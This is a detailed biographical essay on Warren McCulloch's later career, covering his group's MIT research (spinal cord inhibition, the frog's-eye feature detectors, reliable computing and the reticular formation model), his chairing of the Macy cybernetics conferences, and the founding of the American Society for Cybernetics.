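Abraham's biography *Rebel Genius* (2016) portrays McCulloch as repeatedly remaking himself, from neurophysiologist to engineer. Abraham resists dividing him into separate occupations, but Casper (2017), in *Tara H. Abraham, Rebel Genius*, reports that she does not merge them into one identity either.

His theories support her first point. He wanted a logic of loops partly because of what he had seen in patients. Once he had one, he presented it to psychiatrists as an account of neurosis, but few of them accepted it.

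The laboratory's daily work is easier to separate from cybernetics. Freezing brains and testing insulin responses required chemists and skilled technicians, not a calculus of neurons, and Kay notes that McCulloch's mathematical work was not central to his programme at Illinois. In *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), McCulloch said that most of his publications concerned the physics and chemistry of animals' brains and bodies. Carbon dioxide therapy was more closely connected to cybernetics, since he explained it by closed loops, but he did not say that the theory had suggested the treatment.

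In 1952 he gave up clinical work. He wrote that the work on schizophrenia stopped when he "left Illinois and psychiatry", and that he knew of nobody who would continue it. He continued to collaborate with Pitts and Lettvin at MIT.

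## What did he and his group work on at MIT?

McCulloch gave up a full professorship in 1952 to become a research associate at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. By McCulloch's account, Norbert Wiener arranged the post with Julius Stratton, the laboratory's first director, and Jerome Wiesner, then its associate director. Lettvin, in *Warren and Walter*, adds that Pitts had prompted Wiener to do this, and that McCulloch accepted because he badly wanted to return to New England and hoped to learn advanced mathematical methods from Wiener.

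In his short autobiography, *Jerome Lettvin*, Lettvin (1998) wrote that the whole group, including the physiologist Patrick Wall, moved to MIT in 1951. He may be right about himself, since McCulloch remembered joining Lettvin and Pitts there. But McCulloch probably moved in 1952, the year MIT (1969) gave in its notice of his death.

McCulloch and his colleagues were research staff, not faculty, and Wiesner protected them. McCulloch no longer had a psychiatry department to serve, and he used the freedom to give up experiments as well as patients. Lettvin thought laboratory work had bored McCulloch since about 1948. Much of the group's money was military. Its best-known paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), acknowledged support from the US Army, Air Force and Navy and from Bell Telephone Laboratories.

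### The break with Wiener

In 1952 Wiener wrote to Wiesner from Mexico City to end all relations with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin. Lettvin remembered the message as a registered letter, but the journalist Amanda Gefter quotes an angry telegram in an article that The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2016) reprints in annotated form. Neither account gives the month, so it isn't clear whether McCulloch had already arrived at MIT.

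Lettvin blamed a personal misunderstanding that Wiener's family had manipulated, but he refused to say what it was. Gefter, relying on a biography of Wiener by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, writes that Wiener's wife, Margaret, wanted to keep him away from McCulloch and falsely told him that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced their daughter when she stayed at McCulloch's house in Chicago. The commentator in The Open Notebook asks how anyone knows the story was false, which the article doesn't explain. Lettvin's word can't settle the question either, because he was one of the injured parties.

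McCulloch lost the teacher he had come for. Lettvin recalled that McCulloch then lost interest in the mathematics of continuous processes, Wiener's field, and looked for a new kind of logic instead.

Pitts lost much more. He had been studying large, randomly connected nets of neurons, and had shown that a pattern of activity at one surface would produce a related pattern at another. In 1951 he wanted Lettvin to test this on a slab of living cortex by stimulating one edge and recording from the other. After the break he destroyed everything he had written under Wiener, and his theory of random nets never appeared. He kept planning experiments for a few years, but wrote almost nothing after about 1958.

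### The spinal cord

Pitts designed the group's first major experiment at MIT, published in 1955. In cats, Lettvin and Wall stimulated a dorsal root, one of the bundles of fibres that carry sensation into the spinal cord, and measured the voltage at many points inside the cord. The group used these voltages to calculate where current was entering and leaving the cells at each moment. Several people spent almost a year doing the arithmetic by hand.

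They found that a volley of impulses in one root could block a second volley that came in through the neighbouring root about 10 milliseconds later. The block kept the second volley out of some of its own branches, before it reached the next cell. Cowan, who worked as McCulloch's research assistant, considered this the discovery of presynaptic inhibition, in which one incoming fibre inhibits another. In the 1943 model, inhibition acted only on the receiving cell.

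### How they recorded from the frog's eye

Alex Andrew, a visitor from Scotland, started the group's work on frog vision in the mid-1950s. He found places in the frog's brain that responded to a moving spot of light even when the spot was too dim to cause a response when it was switched on or off. Andrew soon left, and Lettvin continued the work with Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who had just studied the frog's optic nerve with an electron microscope at Harvard.

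A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will jump at almost anything that has the size and movement of an insect. Its eyes do not follow objects as ours do, which makes it easier to know what part of the scene a nerve fibre is responding to. Earlier physiologists, notably Keffer Hartline and Horace Barlow, had tested the frog's eye mainly with small spots of light and found fibres that responded when a light came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were the wrong test, because if the eye picks out particular patterns, an experimenter has to show it things that matter to a frog to find them.

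The earlier recordings had also missed most of the fibres in the nerve. Maturana had counted about half a million, ten times the previous estimate, and only about 3 per cent of them had a sheath of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up impulses. Hartline and Barlow had recorded only from these. For more than six months Lettvin and Maturana could not record from the others. According to Lettvin, they finally succeeded by accident. The standard test was to switch the light on and off and push the electrode deeper if nothing happened. When Maturana reached out to do this, the loudspeaker sounded because the fibre was responding to his moving hand.

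In the full experiment they opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye or over its brain, and laid the animal on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where it kept still. They placed a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the eye. Small objects on magnets clung to the inside, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet on the outside.

They sorted nearly all the fibres into four classes. Each fibre responds only to events in one patch of the scene, its receptive field. In the table, one degree is about twice the width of the full moon.

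| Class | Myelin | Width of field | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detectors | No | About 2° | A sharp edge, moving or still |
| Net convexity detectors | No | A few degrees | A small dark object with a curved edge or a corner |
| Moving-edge detectors | Yes | About 12° | Any edge, but only while it moves |
| Net dimming detectors | Yes | About 15° | A drop in light |

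The convexity detectors, which the group was tempted to call "bug perceivers", surprised them most. When they moved a dark square 8 degrees wide through a field of about 7 degrees, the fibre did not respond if a straight side went first, but responded well if a corner did. If a small object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing until the experimenters darkened the room for a tenth of a second, and then it stayed silent. The fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It gave an excellent response when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but none when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

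The fibres lie in no order within the nerve, but they become ordered when they reach the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain. Each class ends in its own layer, each layer forms a map of the retina, and the four maps line up. The group cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to grow back. The fibres returned to the right region and layer. In one frog, a single point in the tectum responded to an area twice as wide as before, but fibres from distant parts of the retina had not mixed.

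### Were they right about the fibres?

The frog experiments showed that the retina analyses the image before any signal leaves the eye, whereas physiologists had generally assumed that the eye sends the brain a rough copy of the pattern of light. Barlow and two colleagues agreed with much of this in 1964, after similar work on rabbits, but they wrote that they did "not feel happy with the names they give their units", as Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) reports. The complaint is reasonable, because a name like "convexity detector" suggests that the fibre measures curvature, while the experiments only showed which of the objects tried had worked best. Lettvin and his colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that isolating curvature would require trying every arrangement of three spots moving in many different ways, which was hardly possible.

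Lettvin himself raised a more serious doubt. In 1959 the group had argued that the signals it recorded in the upper layers of the tectum came from the endings of optic nerve fibres. In 1991 Lettvin and Arthur Grant showed that the easily recorded signals came from parts of the tectum's own cells, and that each reflected the activity of many neighbouring retinal cells of the same type. This affects the evidence for convexity detectors, because all the sample recordings of them in the 1959 paper came from the tectum. The four classes are probably still valid, since each pooled signal came from cells of one type. But the convexity detector samples do not show what a single fibre does. In 1998 Lettvin knew of nobody who had repeated the recordings from unmyelinated fibres in the nerve.

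The result also applies less directly to people than to frogs. Cowan pointed out that the retinas of cats and primates are less specialised than the frog's, and that much of their feature detection happens in the visual cortex.

### Who did the frog experiments?

Lettvin and Maturana did the experiments. Lettvin said that Maturana had a delicacy in surgery that he himself lacked, and recalled that McCulloch and Pitts raised questions that he and Maturana had to answer with new tests. Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT, helped write the paper. Papert (1965), in *Introduction to Embodiments of Mind by Warren S. McCulloch*, also credits Lettvin and Maturana with the experiments.

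Later writers have sometimes given McCulloch more credit for the frog work. Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, uses it as his example of how McCulloch tested philosophical ideas by experiment. That is fair if it means that McCulloch supplied the question, which he and Pitts had raised in their 1947 paper on how we recognise shapes. Umpleby also says that the signals from the eye started an action instead of giving the brain data for a decision. The experiments didn't show this, because the frogs were lying still under a cloth.

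### Kant's question and the 1943 model

Since his Yale days, McCulloch had wanted to find in the body the structure that Kant thought the mind brings to experience. In the frog paper, the group claimed to have found an example. The retina's four operations determine what kinds of things a frog can see, and the group called this inherited structure "the physiological synthetic a priori", after Kant's term for knowledge about the world that doesn't come from experience. The regrowth of the nerve is evidence that the wiring is largely built in. But Kant was concerned with things like space and causality, which are very different from a frog's readiness to notice small dark objects, so the experiments support McCulloch's method better than they support Kant's conclusions.

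They also departed from the 1943 model, which had treated each impulse as a true or false statement. The frog's fibres also sent all-or-none impulses, but the group now took a fibre's activity to measure how much of some quality was present. A moving-edge detector, for example, fired faster when the edge moved faster. Much of the work that the 1947 paper had assigned to the brain turned out, in the frog, to happen in the eye or not at all.

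Gefter writes that the frog result shook Pitts's faith in logic and deepened his despair. She quotes Lettvin, who said Pitts had seen that logic did not play the central part one would have expected. But in *Warren and Walter*, Lettvin says Pitts had turned away from logic between 1944 and 1951, and by 1952 was insisting on facts about real nervous systems. If so, the result can't have been much of a shock to him. It didn't refute the 1943 model either, since the retina is itself a network of nerve cells and the model didn't specify where in the body the computing had to happen.

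### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

McCulloch himself spent much of his time on how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts, a problem that John von Neumann had urged on him. Brains go on working even though nerve cells misfire, their thresholds drift, and some die.

The obvious answer is to use several copies and take a vote. Suppose that a neuron gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and that three such neurons do the same job independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail or if all three do:

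3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The error falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. But something has to count the votes, and if that is another neuron that fails 10 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong when the vote is wrong and the counter works, or when the vote is right and the counter fails:

0.028 × 0.9 + 0.972 × 0.1 = 0.122.

This is worse than using one neuron. Von Neumann avoided this problem by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines, so that no single component determined the result, but his method needed a great many extra components.

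McCulloch worked on the problem with Manuel Blum and Leo Verbeek. They developed a logic in which a neuron might compute the wrong function, as well as receive the wrong inputs. If its threshold slips from 2 to 1, for example, it computes OR instead of AND. They replaced von Neumann's scheme, in which each neuron received signals from two others and sent signals to two, with nets in which each neuron was connected to many. They still could not make errors as rare as they liked with a fixed amount of redundancy.

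Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 that this was possible for messages. If a sender encodes long messages as a whole and keeps the rate below a limit called the channel's capacity, errors can become as rare as anyone likes without the rate falling towards zero. Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan, working in McCulloch's laboratory, found the equivalent for computation. They built error-correcting codes into the functions that the neurons computed, which gave a net a capacity for reliable computing like a channel's capacity for messages.

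Their proof needed two strong assumptions. One was that a neuron with many inputs fails no more often than a neuron with few, which seems doubtful for real cells because every extra connection can also fail. The other was that a neuron can compute any logical function of its inputs, including those that the threshold neurons of 1943 could not. The group's spinal cord work suggests how a real neuron might do this. If each of two incoming fibres can block the other before it reaches the cell, a neuron with a threshold of 1 computes exclusive-or, firing when either input is active alone and staying silent when both are.

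### A model of how an animal makes up its mind

McCulloch's other large theoretical project concerned the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the core of the brainstem. Horace Magoun, who had worked with him in Illinois, had shown that stimulating different parts of it could wake an animal or put it to sleep. Lettvin remembered McCulloch's excitement when he and Selfridge continuously stimulated one part in an animal given a fatal dose of strychnine and stopped its convulsions.

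McCulloch thought the reticular formation commits the whole animal to one kind of behaviour at a time. An animal can't fight and sleep at once, for example. He counted only a few such modes, with between 14 and 18 in human beings. He described the choice of mode as abduction, a term he took from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction means applying a rule to a case to get a fact, while abduction means starting with a fact and some rules and guessing which rule the fact falls under. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass, for instance, might have to guess whether to flee or hunt.

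He worked on a model with the engineer William Kilmer for five or six years. They first tried the theory of coupled oscillators and then that of repeated identical nets, but neither was adequate, so they turned to computer simulation. They based the layout on the anatomy of the reticular formation, where many cells spread their branches in flat discs across the formation's width. Anatomists compared the arrangement to a stack of poker chips. According to *Warren and the Brain Stem Reticular Core*, McCulloch and Kilmer made each chip a module in a string of similar modules, each of which did only a little computing.

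The model works roughly like this:

1. Each module receives a different sample of the signals from the body, the senses and the rest of the brain.
2. From its own sample, it estimates how well each mode of behaviour fits the situation.
3. The modules exchange their estimates and revise them. Those with the most decisive information have the most influence.
4. Modules that favour the same mode reinforce one another through closed loops and inhibit the rest, until the whole string settles on one mode.
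5. When the inputs change, the links between modules weaken for a while, so that the string can settle on a different mode.

No module is permanently in charge. If the smell of food reaches most of the modules but one receives clear signs of a predator, that one can shift the others towards fleeing. McCulloch called this "redundancy of potential command", and Lettvin says McCulloch was thinking of how a navy should be run.

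As McCulloch and Kilmer had hoped, the simulation moved as a unit from one stable mode to another. *A model of vertebrate central command system* (McCulloch, Kilmer and Blum, 1969) presented it in the year of McCulloch's death. The simulation showed that a group of simple parts can reach a decision without a central controller, but it was much weaker as a theory of the brain and did not show that the brainstem works this way. Lettvin complained that nobody could observe the states it described in a real reticular formation, and that McCulloch had for the first time abandoned any basis in measurement. McCulloch admitted that a good model was "still a long way from a clean theory by which to design experiments".

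The model was better suited to a robot, since an engineer doesn't need to know whether an animal works the same way. McCulloch hoped to build it into hardware for a robot that would rove on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach the planet, so the robot would have to decide for itself when to explore and when to back away from danger. McCulloch also belonged to a group under Louis Sutro that was working out the two-eyed vision the robot would need to move around in three dimensions. Late in his life, he still described the hardware as something they were ready to look into.

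### Younger collaborators and *Embodiments of Mind*

By the 1960s McCulloch worked mostly through younger people. Stuart Kauffman came to him for three months in 1967 with the idea of a net of genes in which each gene switches on or off according to two others, by a rule picked at random from the 16 possible ones. In Kauffman's simulations, nets of up to 8,000 genes usually fell into one of a few short cycles of states and stayed there, even though the largest had 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible states. He suggested that each cycle corresponds to a type of cell, which would help explain how one set of genes produces both skin and muscle. McCulloch was delighted, and tried for the rest of his life to find a mathematical method that would extend the result to larger nets.

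Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of artificial intelligence research at MIT, also belonged to his circle. McCulloch supported them, but according to Lettvin he kept out of their field because he felt that a logical machine alone, however clever its program, would achieve nothing.

In 1965 the MIT Press published *Embodiments of Mind*, a selection of McCulloch's papers and essays that included the two famous ones with Pitts. Papert wrote the introduction. He warned readers that McCulloch cared at least as much about questions as about answers, and quoted what McCulloch usually told people who missed the point: "Don't bite my finger, look where I am pointing." Papert also wrote that McCulloch and Pitts had shown that nets of simple neurons could in principle embody something as complex as a number, but that nobody had the mathematics to explain how. He thought this would take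 a theory of complex relations strong enough to connect neurons with knowledge.

McCulloch spent his last years working with Roberto Moreno-Díaz and José Simões da Fonseca to find a logic for relations among three things, such as "A means B to C". The idea resembles the account of consciousness he had learned from von Domarus at Rockland more than thirty years before. Cowan judged that they left the problem largely unsolved.

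## How did he become a leader of cybernetics and first president of its American society?

McCulloch's work as an organiser began in New York in May 1942, during his first year in Chicago. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, had invited a small group to discuss inhibition in the brain, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth presented ideas he had worked out with Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Mai Sugimoto's (杉本) Japanese study of Wiener's early plans, *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, traces these ideas to war work. Wiener and Bigelow were designing a device to aim anti-aircraft guns, and it swung back and forth violently if they made it too sensitive. Rosenblueth knew that the same thing happens in the human body. The three proposed that animals and machines both pursue goals by negative feedback.

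Lawrence Kubie and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead were also in the audience. McCulloch recalled that he and Rosenblueth then tried to persuade Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the foundation's conferences, to hold a series of meetings on these ideas. Sugimoto names Bateson instead of Rosenblueth.

### The Princeton meeting

Before the series began, McCulloch attended a meeting of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945. Wiener proposed the meeting in October 1944, and he, John von Neumann and the computer designer Howard Aiken sent invitations in December. These dates come from letters that Sugimoto found in the archives, which are better evidence than McCulloch's memory, more than twenty years later, that the meeting took place in the winter of 1943–1944.

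At Princeton someone asked McCulloch and the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó how they would study an imaginary sealed box captured from the Germans. Its inputs and outputs were labelled, but its purpose was unknown, and a similar box had exploded when opened. Wiener, who had been snoring, got up and proposed feeding it white noise, a random mixture of all frequencies. McCulloch thought this would fail, because a machine or an animal responds only to signals that match features it can detect. He saw from the face of a stranger, who turned out to be von Neumann, that the man agreed. McCulloch's group later relied on this reasoning in its frog experiments.

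The organisers wanted to turn the meeting into a permanent "Teleological Society", named after the study of purpose. The group never met again because von Neumann turned down a post at MIT. The Macy conferences brought its members together with the people who had heard Rosenblueth in 1942.

### Ten conferences

McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences, which began in March 1946 and were held about every six months until 1948 and then once a year. SNAC wrongly describes them as annual from 1943. Sugimoto puts the first in March 1945, but the manuscript she cites is from 1946. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, describes the early meetings one by one, and Husbands and Holland cover the British guests at the later ones.

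| Conference | Date | Some of the speakers and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–9 March 1946 | Von Neumann on computers; Wiener and Rosenblueth on feedback |
| 2 | October 1946 | Kurt Lewin on social psychology; T. C. Schneirla on army ants |
| 3 | March 1947 | Erik Erikson on child psychiatry |
| 4 | 23–24 October 1947 | Wolfgang Köhler on perception |
| 5 | Spring 1948 | A day on language; Pitts on pecking order in chickens |
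| 6 | 24–25 March 1949 | Heinz von Foerster on memory |
| 7 | March 1950 | Claude Shannon on the redundancy of English |
| 8 | 15–16 March 1951 | Donald MacKay on information |
| 9 | 1952 | Ross Ashby on adaptation |
| 10 | 22–24 April 1953 | Grey Walter on brain activity; McCulloch's summary of the series |

McCulloch wrote that he was fairly free to choose the participants. He and Fremont-Smith agreed on a limit of 25, including guests, and on at least two people from each field, so that every speaker would have a listener who knew the jargon. They didn't keep strictly to either rule. The society's lists add up to 25 people for the second conference but 29 for the third, if all the regular members came. F. S. C. Northrop was the only philosopher among the regulars, and no economist or political scientist ever attended, although Wiener and von Neumann said at the first conference that their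 theories would be useful in both fields.

Other members also influenced the choice of participants. Bateson wanted to make Erikson a regular member, but others objected. Von Neumann asked for a geneticist, and the group invited Max Delbrück to the fifth conference. Delbrück later called the conference "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

### How he ran the sessions

The sessions ran from morning until late evening. McCulloch had Fremont-Smith sit next to him to kick his shins, and relied on Mead to keep track of the discussion and on Pitts to understand everybody. He watched people's faces to guess which side they would take. In his summary for the last conference, he admitted that he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed, because it kept everyone alert.

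It also meant that speakers struggled to finish. McCulloch remembered Wiener loudly asking to finish a sentence while his opponent shouted, "Don't stop me when I am interrupting." Some participants left in tears and never came back. Mead broke a tooth during a heated argument and noticed only after the meeting.

Wiener wrote that the first conference consisted largely of instructive papers, but McCulloch insisted there had been none. The minutes support Wiener's account. According to Sugimoto, von Neumann and Lorente de Nó lectured in the morning, and Wiener and Rosenblueth in the afternoon. McCulloch may have meant that nobody got through a prepared text without interruption.

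McCulloch took sides as chairman. At the fourth conference, Köhler argued that people perceive shapes through continuous electrical fields in the cortex. McCulloch and Pitts, whose own theory used separate all-or-none signals, attacked this as theory without evidence. The psychologist Molly Harrower was so disappointed by Köhler's reception that she threatened to resign, and she had done so by the sixth conference. In 1953 McCulloch still included his objections to such fields in a summary of what he believed most members had agreed on, though he warned them that they might find more consensus in his statement than in the published record.

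### Why the first five left no proceedings

The group recorded some of the early sessions, but McCulloch thought nothing in them was printable. He circulated a summary of the first three conferences, and his papers include a 27-page text from the first, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946). Sugimoto cites a longer manuscript, of at least 67 pages, in a Harvard library. Mead took notes in a shorthand that nobody else can read.

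Publication of the proceedings began with the sixth conference, in 1949. The group asked von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who had come as a guest, to edit them with Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Von Foerster found the existing title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", too long and proposed Wiener's new word, "cybernetics". The members agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

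McCulloch remembered the later conferences as calmer, but Ashby, a British psychiatrist, might have disagreed. Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence of Ashby's second talk in 1952, on whether a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer. Von Foerster appealed to McCulloch, who made Bigelow wait until the end.

The critics had a point, though. Ashby wanted his machine to find new moves by random trial. Jerome Wiesner of MIT replied that random search is no better than going through the possibilities in order, and is worse if it tries some of them twice. For example, a person looking for one card in a shuffled pack of 52 needs 26.5 looks on average if they go through the pack in order, but 52 if they draw a card at random and put it back each time. Ashby later admitted in his journal that he had put too much emphasis on randomness.

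The editors gave up on publishing the tenth conference's discussion because of the constant interruptions and printed three speakers' papers instead. McCulloch told the meeting that he wished Wiener were still with them but understood that Wiener was happily absorbed in relativity. He did not mention that Wiener had broken with him the year before.

### What the conferences added

The conferences added information theory to what Rosenblueth had presented in 1942. The American Society for Cybernetics suggests that they added little else apart from the name, but information theory was a large addition. By McCulloch's account, the members came to see that feedback depends on information about the result of an action, however that information is carried, and not on the energy returned. A pilot, for instance, needs to know where the last movement of the controls has taken the plane. McCulloch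 credited this idea to Bigelow and considered it the central notion of cybernetics.

The conferences probably spread the idea more than they produced it. Wiener had already written in a secret 1942 report that the signals in any control device are messages, and he told the first conference that control engineering was essentially communication engineering.

The members also tried to measure information in the brain. The psychologist John Stroud treated experience as a series of snapshots, each lasting a tenth of a second and containing perhaps a thousand bits, or yes-or-no answers. Over sixty years of sixteen-hour days, this comes to about 10¹³ bits. Von Foerster got a roughly similar figure from how quickly people store and forget things, and McCulloch reported a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The agreement is limited evidence for these estimates, because Stroud's figure depends directly on the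 guess of a thousand bits per snapshot.

### The Ratio Club and Craik's papers

McCulloch came to London in September 1949 to speak on neuroses. The neurologist John Bates was then starting a dining club, later named the Ratio Club, for British scientists who, he said, had had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared. Bates scheduled its first meeting for 13 September so that McCulloch could open it. McCulloch gave "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity", a popular talk he had first given in 1946, in a basement under a nurses' home.

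Husbands and Holland found from the members' letters that almost all the members were disappointed by his talk. Bates had heard McCulloch speak six times and decided that he had chunks of "purple stuff" stored in his memory. Ashby wrote that they did not have much to learn from him, "though he undoubtedly has brains". Alan Turing, whom McCulloch visited in Manchester soon afterwards, later called him a charlatan. Husbands and Holland think the members would have much preferred the talk on neuroses he had given the day before. The members did come to value him, and in July 1953 they gave a whole meeting to his work.

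McCulloch invited four of them to the Macy conferences: the psychiatrist Turner McLardy, MacKay, Ashby and Walter. The invitation was especially important for Ashby, who met von Foerster there and later got a professorship at Illinois through him. McCulloch also passed Ashby's work around the group and praised his book *Design for a Brain* in *Scientific American*.

MacKay, a physicist, spent 1951 in McCulloch's Chicago laboratory. He tested Pitts and McCulloch's 1947 theory of how the brain recognises shapes, and his results were evidence against the scanning mechanism the theory required. McCulloch reported this at the last Macy conference and was pleased, because it showed that experiments could test such ideas.

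In 1952 the two men published a comparison of two codes that nerve cells might use. In the first, a cell either fires or stays silent in each time step, as in the 1943 model. In the second, the length of the gap between impulses carries the message. They calculated that gaps could carry more information, because a cell has to rest after firing but the next cell can detect fine differences in timing. They thought it more likely that several features of an impulse matter than that the brain uses only this second code.

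McCulloch also helped preserve the work of Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who died in 1945 at 31. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik had argued that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of the world and uses them to predict events. McCulloch read the book five times before he saw why Einstein had called it great. Most of Craik's other work lay in government reports, and at the 1949 symposium McCulloch urged his audience to collect and publish it.

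Two senior Cambridge scientists, Frederic Bartlett and Lord Adrian, helped Stephen Sherwood get the papers. Sherwood had worked with McCulloch in Chicago, and the two of them studied and organised the papers. Sherwood edited the resulting book, *The Nature of Psychology* (1966).

### Founding the American Society for Cybernetics

The American Society for Cybernetics grew out of a group that met monthly in Washington from the late 1950s. Stuart Umpleby, a later president, describes its founding in *ASC History*. In 1962 the group appointed a committee to set up a formal society. By early 1964 Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission was leading the effort, and in April the organisers sent about a hundred letters inviting people to take part. They incorporated the society in the District of Columbia on 6 August 1964, with Henshaw as temporary chairman.

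The first directors were Henshaw, John J. Ford of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Douglas E. Knight of IBM, the lawyer William C. Moore, Robert B. Livingston, Donald N. Michael and Walter N. Munster. McCulloch was not a director, but he spoke at the inaugural dinner on 16 October at the Cosmos Club in Washington, along with Bigelow and Northrop. Fremont-Smith chaired the dinner. All four men had attended the first Macy conference. The society also named McCulloch an honorary founder.

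The founders had Cold War reasons for acting when they did. In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) writes that the Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, partly because it hoped to use it to run a planned economy. Some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap", like the missile gap politicians had talked about in 1960. McCulloch gave a different reason, writing that "we" had hesitated to set up a society and finally did so "to forestall the opportunists and the do-gooders". He added that perhaps they would succeed, as the Russians had. Both motives may have played a part, but the Washington group did most of the founding, so McCulloch's reason is better evidence of why he joined in.

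### Who was the first president?

Henshaw led the society first, but McCulloch was its first elected president. A list of past presidents in *American Society for Cybernetics* has Henshaw in office from 1964 to 1966 and McCulloch from 1967 to 1968, and SNAC gives the same dates for McCulloch. The University of Illinois Archives date his election to 1964, which is very unlikely because the society did not appoint a nominating committee until that December. Umpleby attributes McCulloch's election to his work on the Macy conferences.

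The society held its first conference in 1967, during his presidency, at the National Bureau of Standards in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Umpleby doesn't credit McCulloch with any particular decision in office, and von Foerster chaired the board of directors for several years, so McCulloch may have been more of a figurehead than a manager.

### His doubts about social cybernetics

McCulloch's "do-gooders" were would-be social reformers who used the word cybernetics for their own causes. He accepted that societies contain feedback. His 1953 summary mentions arms races, market swings, and isolated communities kept stable by rules about kinship and praise. But he objected that nobody had enough reliable data to apply the mathematics.

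Wiener had explained the problem at the conferences. In an arms race, each country reacts to the other, so it is hard to tell which is the cause. If changes in one country's spending regularly come before changes in the other's, that is statistical evidence of influence. But finding such a pattern requires a long record, and twenty years of annual budgets provide only twenty data points. The governments may also have changed in that time. Late in life McCulloch repeated Wiener's complaint about short records, adding that the data were also corrupted. In the social sciences, he wrote, cybernetics was still "mere suspiration", or sighing.

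In her remarks to the society's first conference, which Umpleby quotes, Mead recalled expecting cybernetics to give researchers a common language for solving complex human problems. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said. She also suggested that the members apply what they knew about communication to how they communicated with one another.

### Honours and the White House post

In 1965 the University of Illinois gave McCulloch an honorary doctorate of science, and Kentucky's governor made him a Kentucky Colonel, an honorary title. The American Society for Cybernetics, in *ASC Awards*, lists him and Robert C. Wood as the holders of its Wiener Medal for 1968, the earliest year on the list. McCulloch was the society's president at the time.

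It is harder to confirm that he was a consultant on science and technology to the Office of the President from 1963 to 1969. The usual list of his posts links the job to John F. Kennedy, but Kennedy was killed in November 1963, so nearly all of the period fell under Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon. Neither SNAC nor the University of Illinois Archives mentions the post in its biography of him. An appointment in 1963 is plausible because Wiesner, who had protected McCulloch's group at MIT, was Kennedy's science adviser, but that connection doesn't show how much advice McCulloch gave, or to whom.

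### The collected works

After Warren McCulloch's death, Rook McCulloch gathered his papers into four volumes, along with more than two dozen pieces by scientists he had influenced. She did not know that her publisher, Intersystems Publications, was in financial trouble. It failed after printing only 300 copies, and the collection was hard to find for more than thirty years. In 2018 the family asked the American Society for Cybernetics for help. According to its *Collection Introduction*, the society obtained the permissions, scanned and reset the papers, and published a second edition. It hopes to publish a third edition that adds newer work building on McCulloch's ideas.
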